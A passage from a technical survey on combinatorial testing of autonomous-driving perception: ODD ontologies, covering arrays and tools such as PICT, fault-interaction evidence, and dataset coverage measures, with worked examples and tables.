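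For real images, a program has to work out the graph from pixels. *RS2G* (2024) argues that the hand-written rules many methods use for this often fail when traffic conditions change drastically, and proposes learning the extraction from data. Learned extraction could also make mistakes. If the network misses the boy behind the van, his image counts as one more street with a van and no pedestrian. This worry is realistic, since Woodlief, in *Bridging the Semantic Gap between Autonomous Vehicle Requirements and Complex Sensor Data*, describes the scene representations that current perception components build as inaccurate or incomplete.

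Braat, Buermann and colleagues (2025), in *What Did I Learn?*, avoided this problem by building knowledge graphs, which have labels and properties on their nodes and edges, from the maps and object data in a driving dataset called NuPlan. They took a snapshot every half second, which gave 72,480 scenes from Boston and 179,144 from Singapore, and searched each for nine patterns, such as "approaches an intersection" or "vehicle driving ahead". For a scene *s*, they defined

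Coverage(*s*) = min(*n*, *c*(*s*)) / *n*,

where *c*(*s*) is the number of training scenes with the same set of patterns and *n* is the number considered sufficient. If *n* is 2,000, a set of patterns that occurs 500 times has a coverage of 0.25.

The nine patterns amount to nine yes-or-no attributes, so this method also flattens the graph, but at a later stage. For example, one vehicle ahead counts the same as three. Braat and colleagues combined coverage with a measure of complexity and compared the resulting score with the errors of a route-planning network they had trained on Singapore and tested on Boston. Errors were slightly smaller where the score was higher, but the correlation was only about −0.1, so the score explained about 1% of the variation in errors.

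Muehlenstädt and Bause (2026), in *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving*, also use graphs so that the number of road users can vary without special handling for each type of scene. *Tree Based Scenario Classification* (2024) keeps named features, such as "oncoming traffic" or "left turn", but defines them as logical formulas over recorded driving data and arranges them in trees.

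### Adding probabilities

A covering array includes rare scenes as readily as common ones, which can distort the measured accuracy. Wiesbrock gives the example of a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. Its measured accuracy is about 94% on a test set of 900 cats and 100 dogs, but about 86% on a set of 100 cats and 900 dogs. In Germany, where the ratio of cats to dogs is 4 to 3, the correct figure is 90.7%.

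In September 2026, Wiesbrock proposed modeling the ODD as a probability distribution. The proposal develops the probabilistically extended ontology (PEON), which Wiesbrock and Großmann introduced in *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems* (2024). A PEON consists of an ontology that divides all scenes into cells and a probability for each cell. Testers draw abstract test cases at random according to these probabilities.

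Engineers could not enter a probability for every cell by hand, so they state how common each value is overall and how the attributes depend on one another, and an algorithm computes the rest. Suppose it snows 5% of the time, it is warm 60% of the time, and it never snows when it is warm. Snow then occurs only in the cold, so the four combinations have probabilities of 5% (cold with snow), 35% (cold without snow), 60% (warm without snow) and 0% (warm with snow). Treating temperature and snow as independent would have put 3% of the tests in warm weather with snow. When several solutions satisfy the rules, the algorithm chooses the one closest to a dependency that the engineers describe, such as a curve of temperature over the day, and can add random variation around it. The number of pedestrians can have its own distribution, with fewer people out in the rain.

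Wiesbrock allows only tree-like graphs to keep the calculation manageable, so engineers have to rework any circular dependencies. Finding the probabilities is harder. Weather services publish figures for rain and fog, but probably no one has measured how often a van half hides a crouching child. Wiesbrock argues that even a rough estimate is better than none, and reports that rough statistical models did significantly better than combinatorial selection in earlier experiments. That is plausible for estimating overall accuracy, but random draws are a poor way to find failures in rare scenes, because a cell with a probability of one in a million will probably not appear in 10,000 tests.

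### Who decides that an ontology is complete

In practice, the people who build an ontology also decide when to stop adding to it. Wiesbrock and Großmann suggest calling training data complete if it contains every combination the ontology permits. This check is useful, but data can pass it and still lack anything the ontology omits. A reasoner can detect contradictions between axioms, but it can't detect that a concept such as "umbrella" is missing.

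Bagschik and colleagues see an advantage in having experts review the ontology instead of the much longer list of scenes, but the reviewers still have to notice what is missing. In the motorway ontology, every vehicle takes up one position whatever its length, so the ontology cannot represent two motorcycles riding alongside one truck. Bagschik and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend using real-world data to find roads that depart from the official design guidelines. Recorded data can also expose gaps directly. In the study by Braat and colleagues, 1,618 scenes from Boston and 5,457 from Singapore, or 2–3% of each set, matched none of the nine patterns, including one scene in which the car seemed to be in a car park.

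The level of detail an ontology needs also depends on the system under test, as Zipfl, Koch and Zöllner (2023) point out in *A Comprehensive Review on Ontologies for Scenario-based Testing*. The colour of a pedestrian's coat matters when testing a camera but may not when testing a radar. Klück and colleagues call the completeness of their ontology a significant concern, because it leaves out the road and everything fixed around it. In test 70 of Wotawa's slides on emergency braking, the car avoids a crash on a dry road but crashes on a wet one.

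## Choosing a small set of tests that covers all t-way combinations

The seven tests that covered every pair of values for pedestrians A and B form a small covering array. A covering array is a table with one row per test and one column per attribute, in which no row breaks a constraint. It has strength *t* if, for every set of *t* columns, each allowed combination of values appears in at least one row. *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints* (Serra, Guan and colleagues, 2026) uses the usual notation: CA(*N*; *t*, *k*, *v*) stands for the arrays of strength *t* with *N* tests and *k* attributes of *v* values each, and CAN(*t*, *k*, *v*) is the smallest possible *N*.

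Lei, Kacker and colleagues, in *IPOG*, illustrate the idea with three yes/no attributes and *t* = 2. With fog, rain and shadow as the attributes, their array looks like this:

| Test | Fog | Rain | Shadow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | no | no | no |
| 2 | no | yes | yes |
| 3 | yes | no | yes |
| 4 | yes | yes | no |

Three attributes form three pairs, and each pair has four combinations of values, so there are 12 pairwise combinations to cover. Each test covers three of them, so at least four tests are needed, and in this array every pairwise combination appears exactly once. Testing every combination of all three attributes would take eight tests.

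### Counting the combinations

The number of *t*-way combinations in a model without constraints is a sum over every possible choice of *t* attributes. Each choice contributes the product of its value counts. For pairs, with *v*₁, …, *v*ₖ as the value counts, the sum simplifies to

½ [(*v*₁ + … + *v*ₖ)² − (*v*₁² + … + *v*ₖ²)].

In the Bosch model of the intersection, the value counts of the ten attributes (5, 4, 3, 3 and six 2s) add up to 27 and their squares to 83, so there are (27² − 83) / 2 = 323 pairs of values from different attributes. The rule about reflections on wet and icy streets forbids two of these pairs, which leaves 321. Without the rule, there are 2,257 three-way combinations. Each forbidden pair appears in 20 of them, one for each value of the other eight attributes, so the rule removes 40 and leaves 2,217.

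Covering all 321 pairs of values takes at least 20 tests, because time of day and street condition alone have 4 × 5 = 20 combinations and a test can show only one of them. Counting pairs gives a weaker lower bound of eight tests, since each test contains 45 pairs. PICT, a free tool from Microsoft, returns 21 tests, at most one more than the minimum.

The same argument works for larger *t*. Covering all *t*-way combinations takes at least as many tests as the product of the *t* largest value counts, provided the constraints allow every combination of those attributes' values, as they do here. The table compares this minimum with the results that Gladisch and colleagues obtained with PICT.

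| *t* | Allowed combinations | Minimum from value counts | Tests from PICT | Time (seconds) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 321 | 20 | 21 | under 1 |
| 3 | 2,217 | 60 | 73 | under 1 |
| 4 | 9,866 | 180 | 210 | under 1 |
| 5 | 29,600 | 360 | 544 | 1 |
| 6 | 60,704 | 720 | 1,224 | 2 |
| 7 | 84,112 | 1,440 | 2,484 | 6 |
| 8 | 75,424 | 2,880 | 4,393 | 11 |

The obstacle in a model of this size is the number of images rather than computing time, since someone has to record or render each image. At *t* = 8, the tests cover nearly half of the 9,216 cells, so there is little point in selecting a subset. Testers usually settle for *t* = 2 or 3 because studies have found that most faults in ordinary software involve only a few parameters.

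A test set can also mix strengths. Czerwonka's *Pairwise Testing in Real World* describes how PICT can cover three-way combinations of a few chosen attributes and only pairs of the rest. If engineers at Bosch suspected that time of day, street condition and contrast interact, they could cover all 4 × 5 × 2 = 40 combinations of those three. The whole set might then need little more than 40 tests instead of 73.

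Constraints always reduce the number of combinations, but they can increase the number of tests. Suppose the small model above forbids rain together with shadow, leaving 11 pairs. Rain has to appear both with and without fog, which takes two tests, neither with a shadow. Shadow also has to appear both with and without fog, which takes two more tests, neither with rain. The pair "no rain, no shadow" then needs a fifth test, whereas four tests covered all 12 pairs without the constraint.

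### Yes/no attributes and logarithmic growth

For pairwise testing of yes/no attributes without constraints, the exact minimum has been known since 1973, when Katona, and independently Kleitman and Spencer, found it. Choi, Kim and Oh (2011), in *Structures and lower bounds for binary covering arrays*, give the result as a binomial coefficient. For *N* of at least 4, the largest number of attributes that *N* tests can cover is

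C(*N* − 1, ⌊*N*/2⌋ − 1),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*, and ⌊*N*/2⌋ is half of *N*, rounded down.

| Tests | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Most yes/no attributes covered | 3 | 4 | 10 | 15 | 35 | 56 | 126 |

With eight tests, the construction sets every attribute to "yes" in test 1. Each attribute is also "yes" in exactly three of the other seven tests, and no two attributes share the same three. There are C(7, 3) = 35 such sets of three, so the eight tests can cover up to 35 attributes. Every pair of attributes takes all four combinations of values. Both are "yes" in test 1. Because their sets of three differ, each is "yes" in some test where the other is "no". Together their sets include at most six of the seven tests, so both are "no" in at least one.

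Choi and colleagues show that an eight-test array can hold at most 35 attributes. They first rearrange the array so that each attribute is "yes" in exactly four tests. Any two attributes must both be "yes" in at least one test, so their sets of four tests must overlap. By a theorem of Erdős, Ko and Rado, at most 35 four-test subsets of the eight can all overlap in this way.

Adding two tests more than triples the number of attributes the array can cover, so the number of tests grows only logarithmically with the number of attributes, while the number of cells doubles with each added attribute. Growth is similar for attributes with more values, but the array starts out larger. Lei and colleagues give the growth as roughly *d*ᵗ log *n* for *n* attributes with *d* values each.

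Gladisch and colleagues also built a model with 34 yes/no attributes, each recording whether a street image contains a particular class of thing, such as a bus or a tunnel. The model has 2³⁴ cells, about 17 billion, and 2,244 pairs. PICT covers the pairs with 13 tests, although 8 are enough according to the formula. PICT also used more tests than necessary in a comparison that Czerwonka reports for 100 yes/no attributes. It used 15, while AETG, a commercial tool, used the minimum of 10.

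The five extra tests don't matter much. The first row of the optimal array requires one photograph containing all 34 classes, including a tunnel, a train, a caravan and a bus. An engineer would have to add constraints before anyone could find images for such an array, and the formula doesn't apply to models with constraints.

### How the tools build an array

Finding the smallest array is hard in general. According to Serra and colleagues, even pairwise testing of yes/no attributes goes from easy to NP-hard once some pairs are forbidden, so no known method solves every large case in reasonable time. Most tools are therefore greedy. At each step, they make the choice that covers the most new combinations and don't reconsider it.

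IPOG, a method by Lei and colleagues, builds the test set one attribute at a time. The slides *Pairwise Testing and Beyond* give an example with two attributes that have two values each and a third that has three. These could be fog, rain and the road user's pose. The method starts with all four combinations of fog and rain. It then adds a pose to each existing test (horizontal growth) and creates new tests for any combinations not yet covered (vertical growth).

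| Test | Fog | Rain | Pose | Step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | no | no | pedestrian | horizontal |
| 2 | no | yes | jogger | horizontal |
| 3 | yes | no | cyclist | horizontal |
| 4 | yes | yes | pedestrian | horizontal |
| 5 | yes | no | jogger | vertical |
| 6 | no | yes | cyclist | vertical |

In test 4, the greedy rule chooses "pedestrian" because it adds two new pairs, one with fog and one with rain. "Jogger" would add only the pair with fog, because test 2 already combines a jogger with rain, and "cyclist" would add only the pair with rain. Four pairs are still missing after test 4. The method creates test 5 to cover "fog, jogger", leaving rain open, and then fills in "no rain" to cover another missing pair, "no rain, jogger". Test 6 covers the remaining two pairs in the same way. Six tests is the minimum here, because three poses and two values of rain make six combinations,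 and each needs its own test.

Greedy choices don't always produce the smallest set of tests. In an example from Lei and colleagues, three attributes have two values and a fourth has three, and IPOG produces 14 tests at *t* = 3. Twelve are enough. One such set combines each value of the fourth attribute with either the four-row array for fog, rain and shadow or the same array with every value reversed, using each version at least once.

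PICT completes one test at a time. Before it starts, it lists every combination of values for each pair of attributes (or each group of *t*) and marks each one as uncovered or excluded. It begins each test with an uncovered combination from the pair of attributes that has the most uncovered combinations left. In the Bosch model, the first test would therefore start with a time of day and a street condition. PICT then repeatedly adds the values that cover the most uncovered combinations. If nothing new fits, it fills the remaining places with randomly chosen values that it has already covered, avoiding exclusions. It stops when no uncovered combinations remain.

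Covering the last combinations takes a disproportionate share of the tests. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *SeqTG*, ran PICT and another greedy tool, Jenny, on 100 random models and found that the final 10% of pairs took about 40% of the tests. A team that can run only the first 60% of the tests would still cover about 90% of the pairs.

Yang and colleagues' method uses PICT to cover the easy pairs and integer programming, an exact optimisation technique, to choose the later tests. For ten attributes with ten values each, which need at least 100 tests, integer programming alone needed 151, against 170 for PICT and 176 for IPOG. On large models with constraints, the average number of tests fell only from 1,116 to 1,089. Saving 27 images helps if collecting each one means driving in snow, but the reduction is too small to determine whether the method is practical.

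### Constraints and out-of-range values

Deleting impossible tests after generating the set can leave possible combinations uncovered. For example, a test with a wet street and no reflection is impossible, but it may be the only test that pairs a wet street with a jogger. PICT avoids this problem by turning each constraint into a list of forbidden combinations before it generates any tests.

The tool also works out what the constraints imply together. If rain always means a wet street, and a wet street always shows a reflection, then rain without a reflection is impossible, even though neither rule excludes that combination on its own. Without this step, the tool would search for a test that cannot exist.

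Czerwonka also recommends that each test contain at most one value outside the permitted range, because a program may stop at the first invalid input and never check the next. The same could happen when testers check whether a vehicle recognises that it has left its ODD. If an image combines a cloudburst with another condition outside the ODD, the system may react to the cloudburst alone, and the test would not show whether it can recognise the other condition. A related problem can occur within the permitted range, since fog dense enough to hide a jogger completely also hides whatever else the test was supposed to combine with the jogger.

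### Starting from tests that already exist

Teams usually start with some images. PICT accepts existing tests as seeds, marks their combinations as covered, and generates only the tests needed to cover the rest. A seed can leave some attributes open for the tool to fill in. Gladisch and colleagues had eight scenarios for their intersection, and these covered 175 of the 321 pairs. PICT added 15 tests, for a total of 23. This is two more than it needed without seeds, but eight of the 23 already had images.

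Seeds are more valuable when the model changes, because a tool that starts again without them may return an entirely different set of tests. Gladisch and colleagues tried this by adding road friction, with the values very low, low, normal and high, to their model of roads and lanes.

| Model | Attributes | Cells | Pairs | Tests from scratch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Road | 7 | 272,160 | 1,185 | 185 |
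| Lane | 8 | 6.8 × 10⁶ | 1,789 | 210 |
| Road and lane | 15 | 1.8 × 10¹² | 6,604 | 420 |
| Road, lane and friction | 16 | 7.4 × 10¹² | 7,088 | 420 |

Adding friction as an attribute quadrupled the number of cells, but a test set built from scratch needed no more tests than before. Other attributes have many more values and determine the size of the array, so friction can vary within the rows they already require.

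Keeping the old tests was less convenient because all 420 had normal friction. Nobody had considered friction when making them, so PICT needed 63 more tests to cover the other three values. Gladisch and colleagues then repeated the exercise ten times, assigning friction at random to the old tests. Nine of the repetitions needed no new tests, and the other needed one. This is a good reason to vary things that the model doesn't yet contain, such as clothing or the make of parked cars, when rendering images. Doing so takes little effort, and if one of them later becomes an attribute, many of the tests needed will already exist, provided that someone recorded the values.

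### Comparison with random choice

Random tests cover most pairs quickly but the last few slowly. Gladisch and colleagues drew random sets of tests from the intersection model, 100 for each set size. Sets of 21 tests, the number PICT needs, missed about 28 pairs, and sets of 50 missed about 3. Sets of 100 usually missed none but sometimes missed one or two.

A short calculation explains these figures. If two attributes have *m* equally likely pairs of values, *n* random tests all miss a given pair with probability (1 − 1/*m*)ⁿ. Summing this over all 323 pairs in the model without its constraint gives an expected 29.7 missing pairs for 21 tests, 3.2 for 50 and 0.15 for 100. Nearly half of the pairs missing from a set of 50 tests combine time of day with street condition, the two attributes with the most pairs of values.

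A covering array is therefore more useful when images are slow or expensive to obtain. An engineer with a simulator could render 100 random images overnight and cover the pairs without any special tool. Three-way combinations are harder to cover at random. A set of 100 random tests would miss about 11 of the 60 combinations of time of day, street condition and sky, whereas PICT covers all three-way combinations with 73 tests.

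Choosing tests at random from a model also covers combinations more easily than real driving does. In the calculation, one test in five has an icy street, a far higher share than in ordinary driving.

### What the guarantee covers

A covering array guarantees that certain combinations appear in the test set, but it doesn't identify which of them make a detector fail. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei point out in *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* that software tests won't detect a fault if they don't include the settings that trigger it. Those settings may involve more than *t* attributes, or an attribute missing from the input model.

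The 21 pairwise tests for the intersection cover at most 21 of its 9,216 cells and at most 21 of the 60 combinations of time of day, street condition and sky. A detector could therefore pass every test and still fail on any of the at least 39 untested combinations. Kuhn and colleagues add that testers can be confident about the combinations in passing tests, but for a neural network that confidence depends on the uniformity assumption.

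Complete pairwise coverage can also be a poor way to look for failures. Wan and Wang (2026) found this in *M³-Test* with models that answer questions about images. They used five ways of altering the image, such as blurring it, and five ways of altering the question, such as adding typing errors, each at four strengths. That makes 20 × 20 = 400 joint alterations of every question. For two Qwen models, they took the questions that each model answered correctly in the original and after every alteration of the image or the question alone. The models answered between 26% and 29% of these wrongly under at least one joint alteration.

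Wan and Wang then compared ways of finding the affected questions with 25 tests each. The smallest possible pairwise array has 25 tests, because the two kinds of alteration have 5 × 5 combinations. The covering arrays found 53–57% of the questions, and always using the greatest strength found 65–68%. A test order learned from other models' failures found about 80%.

The arrays covered every pair of values. But an affected question failed, on average, under fewer than ten of its 400 alterations, so a set of 25 can easily miss them. Many of the tests in the arrays also used weak alterations, which seldom cause failures. Engineers who know which end of a scale is difficult, such as the densest fog or the lowest contrast, can give PICT combinations of those values as seeds and let it generate the remaining tests.

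## Whether perception failures depend on only a few attributes

Covering pairs or triples of values works well if failures depend on only a few attributes at a time. There is good evidence that they do in ordinary software. Most of it comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which began studying the question in 1999.

### Faults in ordinary software

*Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) counts the conditions needed to trigger each failure in 329 error reports from a NASA system that stores and analyses scientific data. For example, the count is two if a microwave oven's controller fails when the power is "High" and the time is 20 minutes. *An Investigation of the Applicability of Design of Experiments to Software Testing* (Kuhn and Reilly, 2002) had already done the same for the Mozilla browser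 and the Apache web server. The NASA percentages below come from *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010).

| Software | Reports | Faults needing one condition | One or two | One to three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mozilla browser | 194 | 28.6% | 76.1% | 95.0% |
| Apache server | 171 | 41.7% | 70.3% | 89.3% |
| NASA data system | 329 | 67% | 93% | 98% |

No fault in the browser or the server needed more than six conditions. Among 109 recalls of medical devices, testing all pairs would have exposed 97% of the flaws, and the most complex flaw needed four conditions. Later data in tutorial slides from SBA Research (2019), including data on the MySQL database, also show no failure that needed more than six conditions. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* calls this pattern the interaction rule: one or two parameters cause most failures, and progressively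 fewer failures involve three or more.

The rule doesn't imply that testing pairs is enough. Kuhn and colleagues warn in their 2010 guide that pairwise testing may miss 10% to 40% or more of bugs. In NASA's Remote Agent, which planned spacecraft operations, pairwise testing found over 80% of the bugs in two categories of planning error but only about half of those in the engine and the interfaces. For high assurance, NIST recommends covering all combinations of four to six values.

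The counts may overrepresent easy bugs because, as Kuhn and Reilly point out, bug reports don't show how thoroughly anyone had tested the software. They may also overstate how many conditions some bugs need, since some Apache reports listed a whole configuration when perhaps only one or two settings mattered. A fault that needs eight conditions would occur so rarely that users might never report it, so the limit of six is weaker evidence than the concentration at one to three.

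### Why a few conditions are enough

The 2010 guide illustrates a two-way fault with a few lines of code that check whether the pressure is below 10 and, if so, whether the volume is above 300. The faulty code runs only if both conditions hold. A single test with a pressure of 5 and a volume of 400 therefore reveals the fault, whatever the other inputs are, unless something else stops the program first.

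Programmers seldom check many variables at once, which would explain why most faults need few conditions. SBA Research's slides compare the fault data with 7,685 expressions from "if" and "while" statements in avionics software. The number of variables per expression has a similar distribution to the number of conditions per fault in untested software. Testing then removes the easy-to-find faults first, so the remaining ones tend to need more conditions.

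Rain and darkness affect a neural network's output by changing the pixels, not by triggering a statement in the code that checks for rain at night. How much the changed pixels alter the detector's scores depends on the rest of the picture, so a combination of attributes usually raises the failure rate without making failure certain.

A poster by Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues, *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets*, nevertheless describes driving accidents in the older terms. It counts a camera's failure to recognise a white truck against a bright sky as a two-factor failure, and a sensor failure because of the car's angle, rain and the direction of the sun as a three-factor one. People identified these conditions after the accidents. The same camera may have recognised many other white trucks against bright skies, whereas the faulty code in the pressure example would fail every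 time.

### Main effects and interactions

Suppose a detector's miss rate *p* depends on three yes/no attributes: night (*x*₁), rain (*x*₂) and low contrast between the pedestrian and the background (*x*₃). Each *x* is 1 if the condition is present and 0 if not. The miss rate is then

*p* = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + *b*₃*x*₃ + *b*₁₂*x*₁*x*₂ + *b*₁₃*x*₁*x*₃ + *b*₂₃*x*₂*x*₃ + *b*₁₂₃*x*₁*x*₂*x*₃.

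Here *b*₀ is the miss rate on a dry day with high contrast. The main effects *b*₁, *b*₂ and *b*₃ are the changes each condition causes alone. The other four coefficients are interactions, the changes left over after adding up the effects of fewer conditions. With eight coefficients, the formula can reproduce any eight miss rates, so using it requires no assumptions about the detector. Testing only pairs means assuming that *b*₁₂₃ is close to zero.

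In this invented example, the detector may miss at most 10% of pedestrians in any cell:

| Conditions present | Miss rate | Sum of *b*₀ and main effects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| none | 1% | 1% |
| night | 3% | 3% |
| rain | 2% | 2% |
| low contrast | 4% | 4% |
| night, rain | 4% | 4% |
| night, low contrast | 6% | 6% |
| rain, low contrast | 5% | 5% |
| night, rain, low contrast | 40% | 7% |

All the pairwise interactions are zero, and *b*₁₂₃ is 33 percentage points. The four-row pairwise array given earlier for fog, rain and shadow also works for these attributes, and contains the cell with no conditions and the three cells with two conditions. With equal numbers of images in each row, the average miss rate is 4%, no row exceeds 6%, and the detector passes. Reversing every value gives another valid pairwise array, which includes the cell with all three conditions and its 40% miss rate. Whether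 pairwise testing finds the problem here therefore depends on which array the tool produces.

Including the dangerous cell doesn't guarantee detection either, because a single image from it has a 60% chance of passing. With a fault behind a branch, a single test would be certain to expose it.

A combination of conditions can also violate the requirement without any interaction. If the limit were 6%, every cell with one or two conditions would pass, but the main effects alone would predict 7% when all three conditions are present. A failure that appears only when three conditions coincide is therefore not evidence of a three-way interaction.

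### Small effects that add up

An early experiment on driving networks shows how hard it can be to tell the two explanations apart. In *A Combinatorial Approach to Testing Deep Neural Network-based Autonomous Driving Systems*, Chandrasekaran, Lei and colleagues (2021) tested three networks from a Udacity competition that predict a steering angle from camera images. They used 19 images and seven kinds of alteration, such as blur, brightness and rotation, each with ten settings. For each image, they kept only the settings that changed every network's steering by at most 2.5 degrees when applied alone. They then built pairwise test sets from these apparently harmless settings.

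Many of the combinations were harmful. For one image, 29 of 121 tests changed the Autumn network's steering by more than the permitted amount, and 95 did so for the Chauffeur network. The third network, Rambo, was much steadier and passed every test for eight of the images, even at the strictest limit of 2.5 degrees.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues regard these results as initial support for the idea that a small number of alterations triggers failures. The support is weak, because each test could apply up to seven alterations at once and the researchers ran no three-way tests for comparison. Four shifts of up to 2.5 degrees in the same direction could add up to more than even their loosest limit of 7.5 degrees without interacting. Some failures may not have been errors, since rotating or shifting a road image can change the correct steering angle.

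In *VLTest*, Duan, Lin and Yang (2026) directly separated additive failures from interactions. They tested models that answer questions about images or judge whether a text matches an image. Each joint test had four versions: the original, one with only the image altered, one with only the text altered, and one with both altered. They counted a failure on the fourth version as a joint failure only if the model was correct on the other three.

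For models that expose their scores, they calculated a margin, the log-probability of the best correct answer minus that of the wrong answer given in the joint test. If the two alterations simply add up,

joint margin = image-only margin + text-only margin − original margin.

Suppose the original margin is 2.0 and the two alterations, each applied alone, reduce it to 0.8 and 0.9. The predicted joint margin is −0.3, so the model should fail even if the alterations don't interact. If the predicted margin is positive but the model still fails, an interaction must have caused the failure.

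Of 84,768 joint failures, 83.5% were additive and 16.5% required an interaction. The share requiring an interaction ranged from 13.8% to 22.6% across the six combinations of task and model. The joint margin was usually less negative than it would have been if the two effects had simply added, so the effects tended to partly cancel.

If detectors behave similarly, engineers could predict many joint failures from single-attribute tests by recording the detector's scores as well as whether it passed. For example, a detector might barely find a pedestrian in fog and barely find one in low contrast. Recording only "pass" for each test would hide how close it came to failing both.

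### Predicting triples from pairs

In *TestifAI*, Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026) examined whether results with one or two alterations predict accuracy with three. They used five tasks: recognising handwritten digits, classifying small photographs, detecting objects in driving images, reading traffic signs, and judging whether two questions have the same meaning. Each task had three alterations with strengths from 0 to 5. This gives 6³ = 216 combinations, of which one has no alteration, 15 have one, 75 have two and 125 have three. They trained a random forest, a model made of many decision trees, on the 91 combinations with at most two alterations and used it to predict accuracy on the other 125.

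They define independence by multiplying accuracies. If three alterations, each applied alone, leave accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%, the predicted joint accuracy is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 50.4%. Adding the failure rates instead would predict an accuracy of 40%. A measured accuracy of 45% would suggest a harmful interaction under the first rule and a protective one under the second.

The product rule also counts the model's original errors more than once. The driving-image detector is 82.2% accurate on unaltered images, so for three alterations that have no effect, the rule would predict an accuracy of 0.822³, or about 56%. Dividing each result by the original accuracy before multiplying them, then multiplying the product by the original accuracy once, would correct this. The random forest avoids the problem because it learns from measured results instead of using the rule.

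Over 90% of the forest's estimates were within ten percentage points of the measured accuracy. This figure includes the 91 combinations used for training, so up to 21 of the other 125, or about one in six, could have had larger errors. Arif and colleagues also averaged the accuracy over the 27 combinations in which all three strengths were at least 3. None of these were used for training, and the forest's estimate of the average was off by at most 10.9 points on any task.

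This is fairly good evidence that average accuracy follows mostly from single and paired effects, although Arif and colleagues chose the forest's settings using some measured three-way results. An error of ten points is too large for checking a requirement that a model miss fewer than 1% of pedestrians. Arif and colleagues warn that the method may be inaccurate for models with strong higher-order effects, and suggest adding a modest number of three-way tests.

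### Failures that reduced test sets miss

The average failure rate can also be low even when failures affect many different inputs. In Wan and Wang's study, a quarter or more of the Qwen questions failed only under joint alterations, but fewer than 0.6% of the individual joint tests behind that figure failed. Wan and Wang also checked how many questions would pass a smaller test set and still fail elsewhere among the 400 joint alterations.

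| Model | Questions that passed all single alterations | Failed at least one joint test | Failed elsewhere after passing the 25 strongest | Failed elsewhere after passing 100 equal-strength tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BLIP-2 | 145 | 61% | 42% | 30% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 550 | 21% | 9% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 540 | 29% | 14% | 8% |
| Qwen3-VL | 658 | 26% | 11% | 7% |

The last two columns are shares of the questions that passed the smaller set. The 25 strongest tests use the maximum strength for each pair of image and text alterations. The 100 equal-strength tests cover all four strengths, but each test uses the same strength for the image and the text.

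In one case, Qwen2.5-VL answered a question correctly under each alteration alone and under all 25 of the strongest combinations. It failed under four other combinations, which paired blur with confused characters such as "3" for "e". In one of these, mild blur and slightly stronger character errors changed its answer from "black" to "brown". Stronger alterations aren't always harder, partly because Wan and Wang generated the text errors separately for each strength, so the errors could fall on different words.

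This failure involves either two attributes or four, depending on how the tester defines them. Wan and Wang's covering arrays have four: the type and strength of the image alteration, and the type and strength of the text alteration. The failure depends on all four values, so a pairwise array can easily miss it. If the tester instead combines type and strength into one attribute for the image and one for the text, with values such as "blur at strength 1", the failure involves only two attributes. But each attribute then has 20 values, so covering every pair takes all 400 tests.

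Random variation explains little of the gap. When Wan and Wang reran the Qwen failures, about 90% recurred, while fewer than 1% of a matched set of passing tests failed. They also reviewed 71 failures from questions that had failed only once, where a grading mistake would matter most, and judged 57 valid.

The failures were concentrated in particular questions. If all questions were equally vulnerable, about 5% of Qwen2.5-VL's questions would have failed two or more joint tests, but 22% did. Something about the question or picture that the four attributes don't describe must make some inputs more fragile.

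### Altered images as stand-ins for scenes

All four experiments altered finished images or text and treated the alterations as stand-ins for real conditions. None of them systematically varied the weather, a pedestrian's pose or occlusion in the scene itself. Darkening a daytime photograph imitates some effects of night, but it doesn't add headlights or their reflections off a wet road. Those reflections occur only when darkness, water and traffic are present together, so altered photographs probably miss some of the interactions that matter most on roads.

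They can also exaggerate the difficulty, because several strong alterations may make an image unrecognisable even to a person. Arif and colleagues tried to screen out such images with an automatic quality score, but found that some recognisable and unrecognisable images had the same score. It is therefore unwise to assume that 16.5% of a pedestrian detector's joint failures also require an interaction.

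A simulator would allow a more direct test. Engineers could render scenes in all eight combinations of night, rain and low contrast, keeping everything else the same or varying it at random. They could then estimate the three-way interaction from the eight miss rates:

*b*₁₂₃ = *p*₁₁₁ − *p*₁₁₀ − *p*₁₀₁ − *p*₀₁₁ + *p*₁₀₀ + *p*₀₁₀ + *p*₀₀₁ − *p*₀₀₀,

where the subscripts show which conditions are present. With 500 independent images per cell, or 4,000 in total, the standard error in the invented example would be about three percentage points. That is precise enough to detect an interaction of 33 points easily, but not one of two or three.

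## Measuring how many attribute combinations a dataset contains

Few teams can render 500 images for each of eight cells. Most start from images that someone has already recorded, and they first need to know which combinations of attribute values those images contain. The usual measure is combinatorial coverage. For a dataset *D* and strength *t*,

coverage = (number of allowed *t*-way combinations that appear in *D*) / (number of allowed *t*-way combinations).

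Qin, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, give this formula for sets of software tests and credit it to Dalal and colleagues. It works in the same way for six labelled images:

| Image | Light | Glare from the sun | Pedestrian partly hidden |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | day | no | no |
| 2 | day | no | yes |
| 3 | day | yes | no |
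| 4 | evening | no | no |
| 5 | night | no | no |
| 6 | day | no | no |

Light has three values (day, evening and night) and the other two attributes have two each, so there are 3 × 2 + 3 × 2 + 2 × 2 = 16 pairs of values. The sun can't cause glare at night, so a constraint removes the pair of night and glare, leaving 15.

| Attributes | Allowed pairs | Pairs in the images | Missing pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
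| Light and glare | 5 | 4 | evening with glare |
| Light and hidden | 6 | 4 | evening with hidden, night with hidden |
| Glare and hidden | 4 | 3 | glare with hidden |
| Total | 15 | 11 | |

Pairwise coverage is 11/15, or 73%. Image 6 doesn't increase it because image 1 already has the same values. Two more images would complete the pairs, one of a partly hidden pedestrian in evening glare and one of a partly hidden pedestrian at night.

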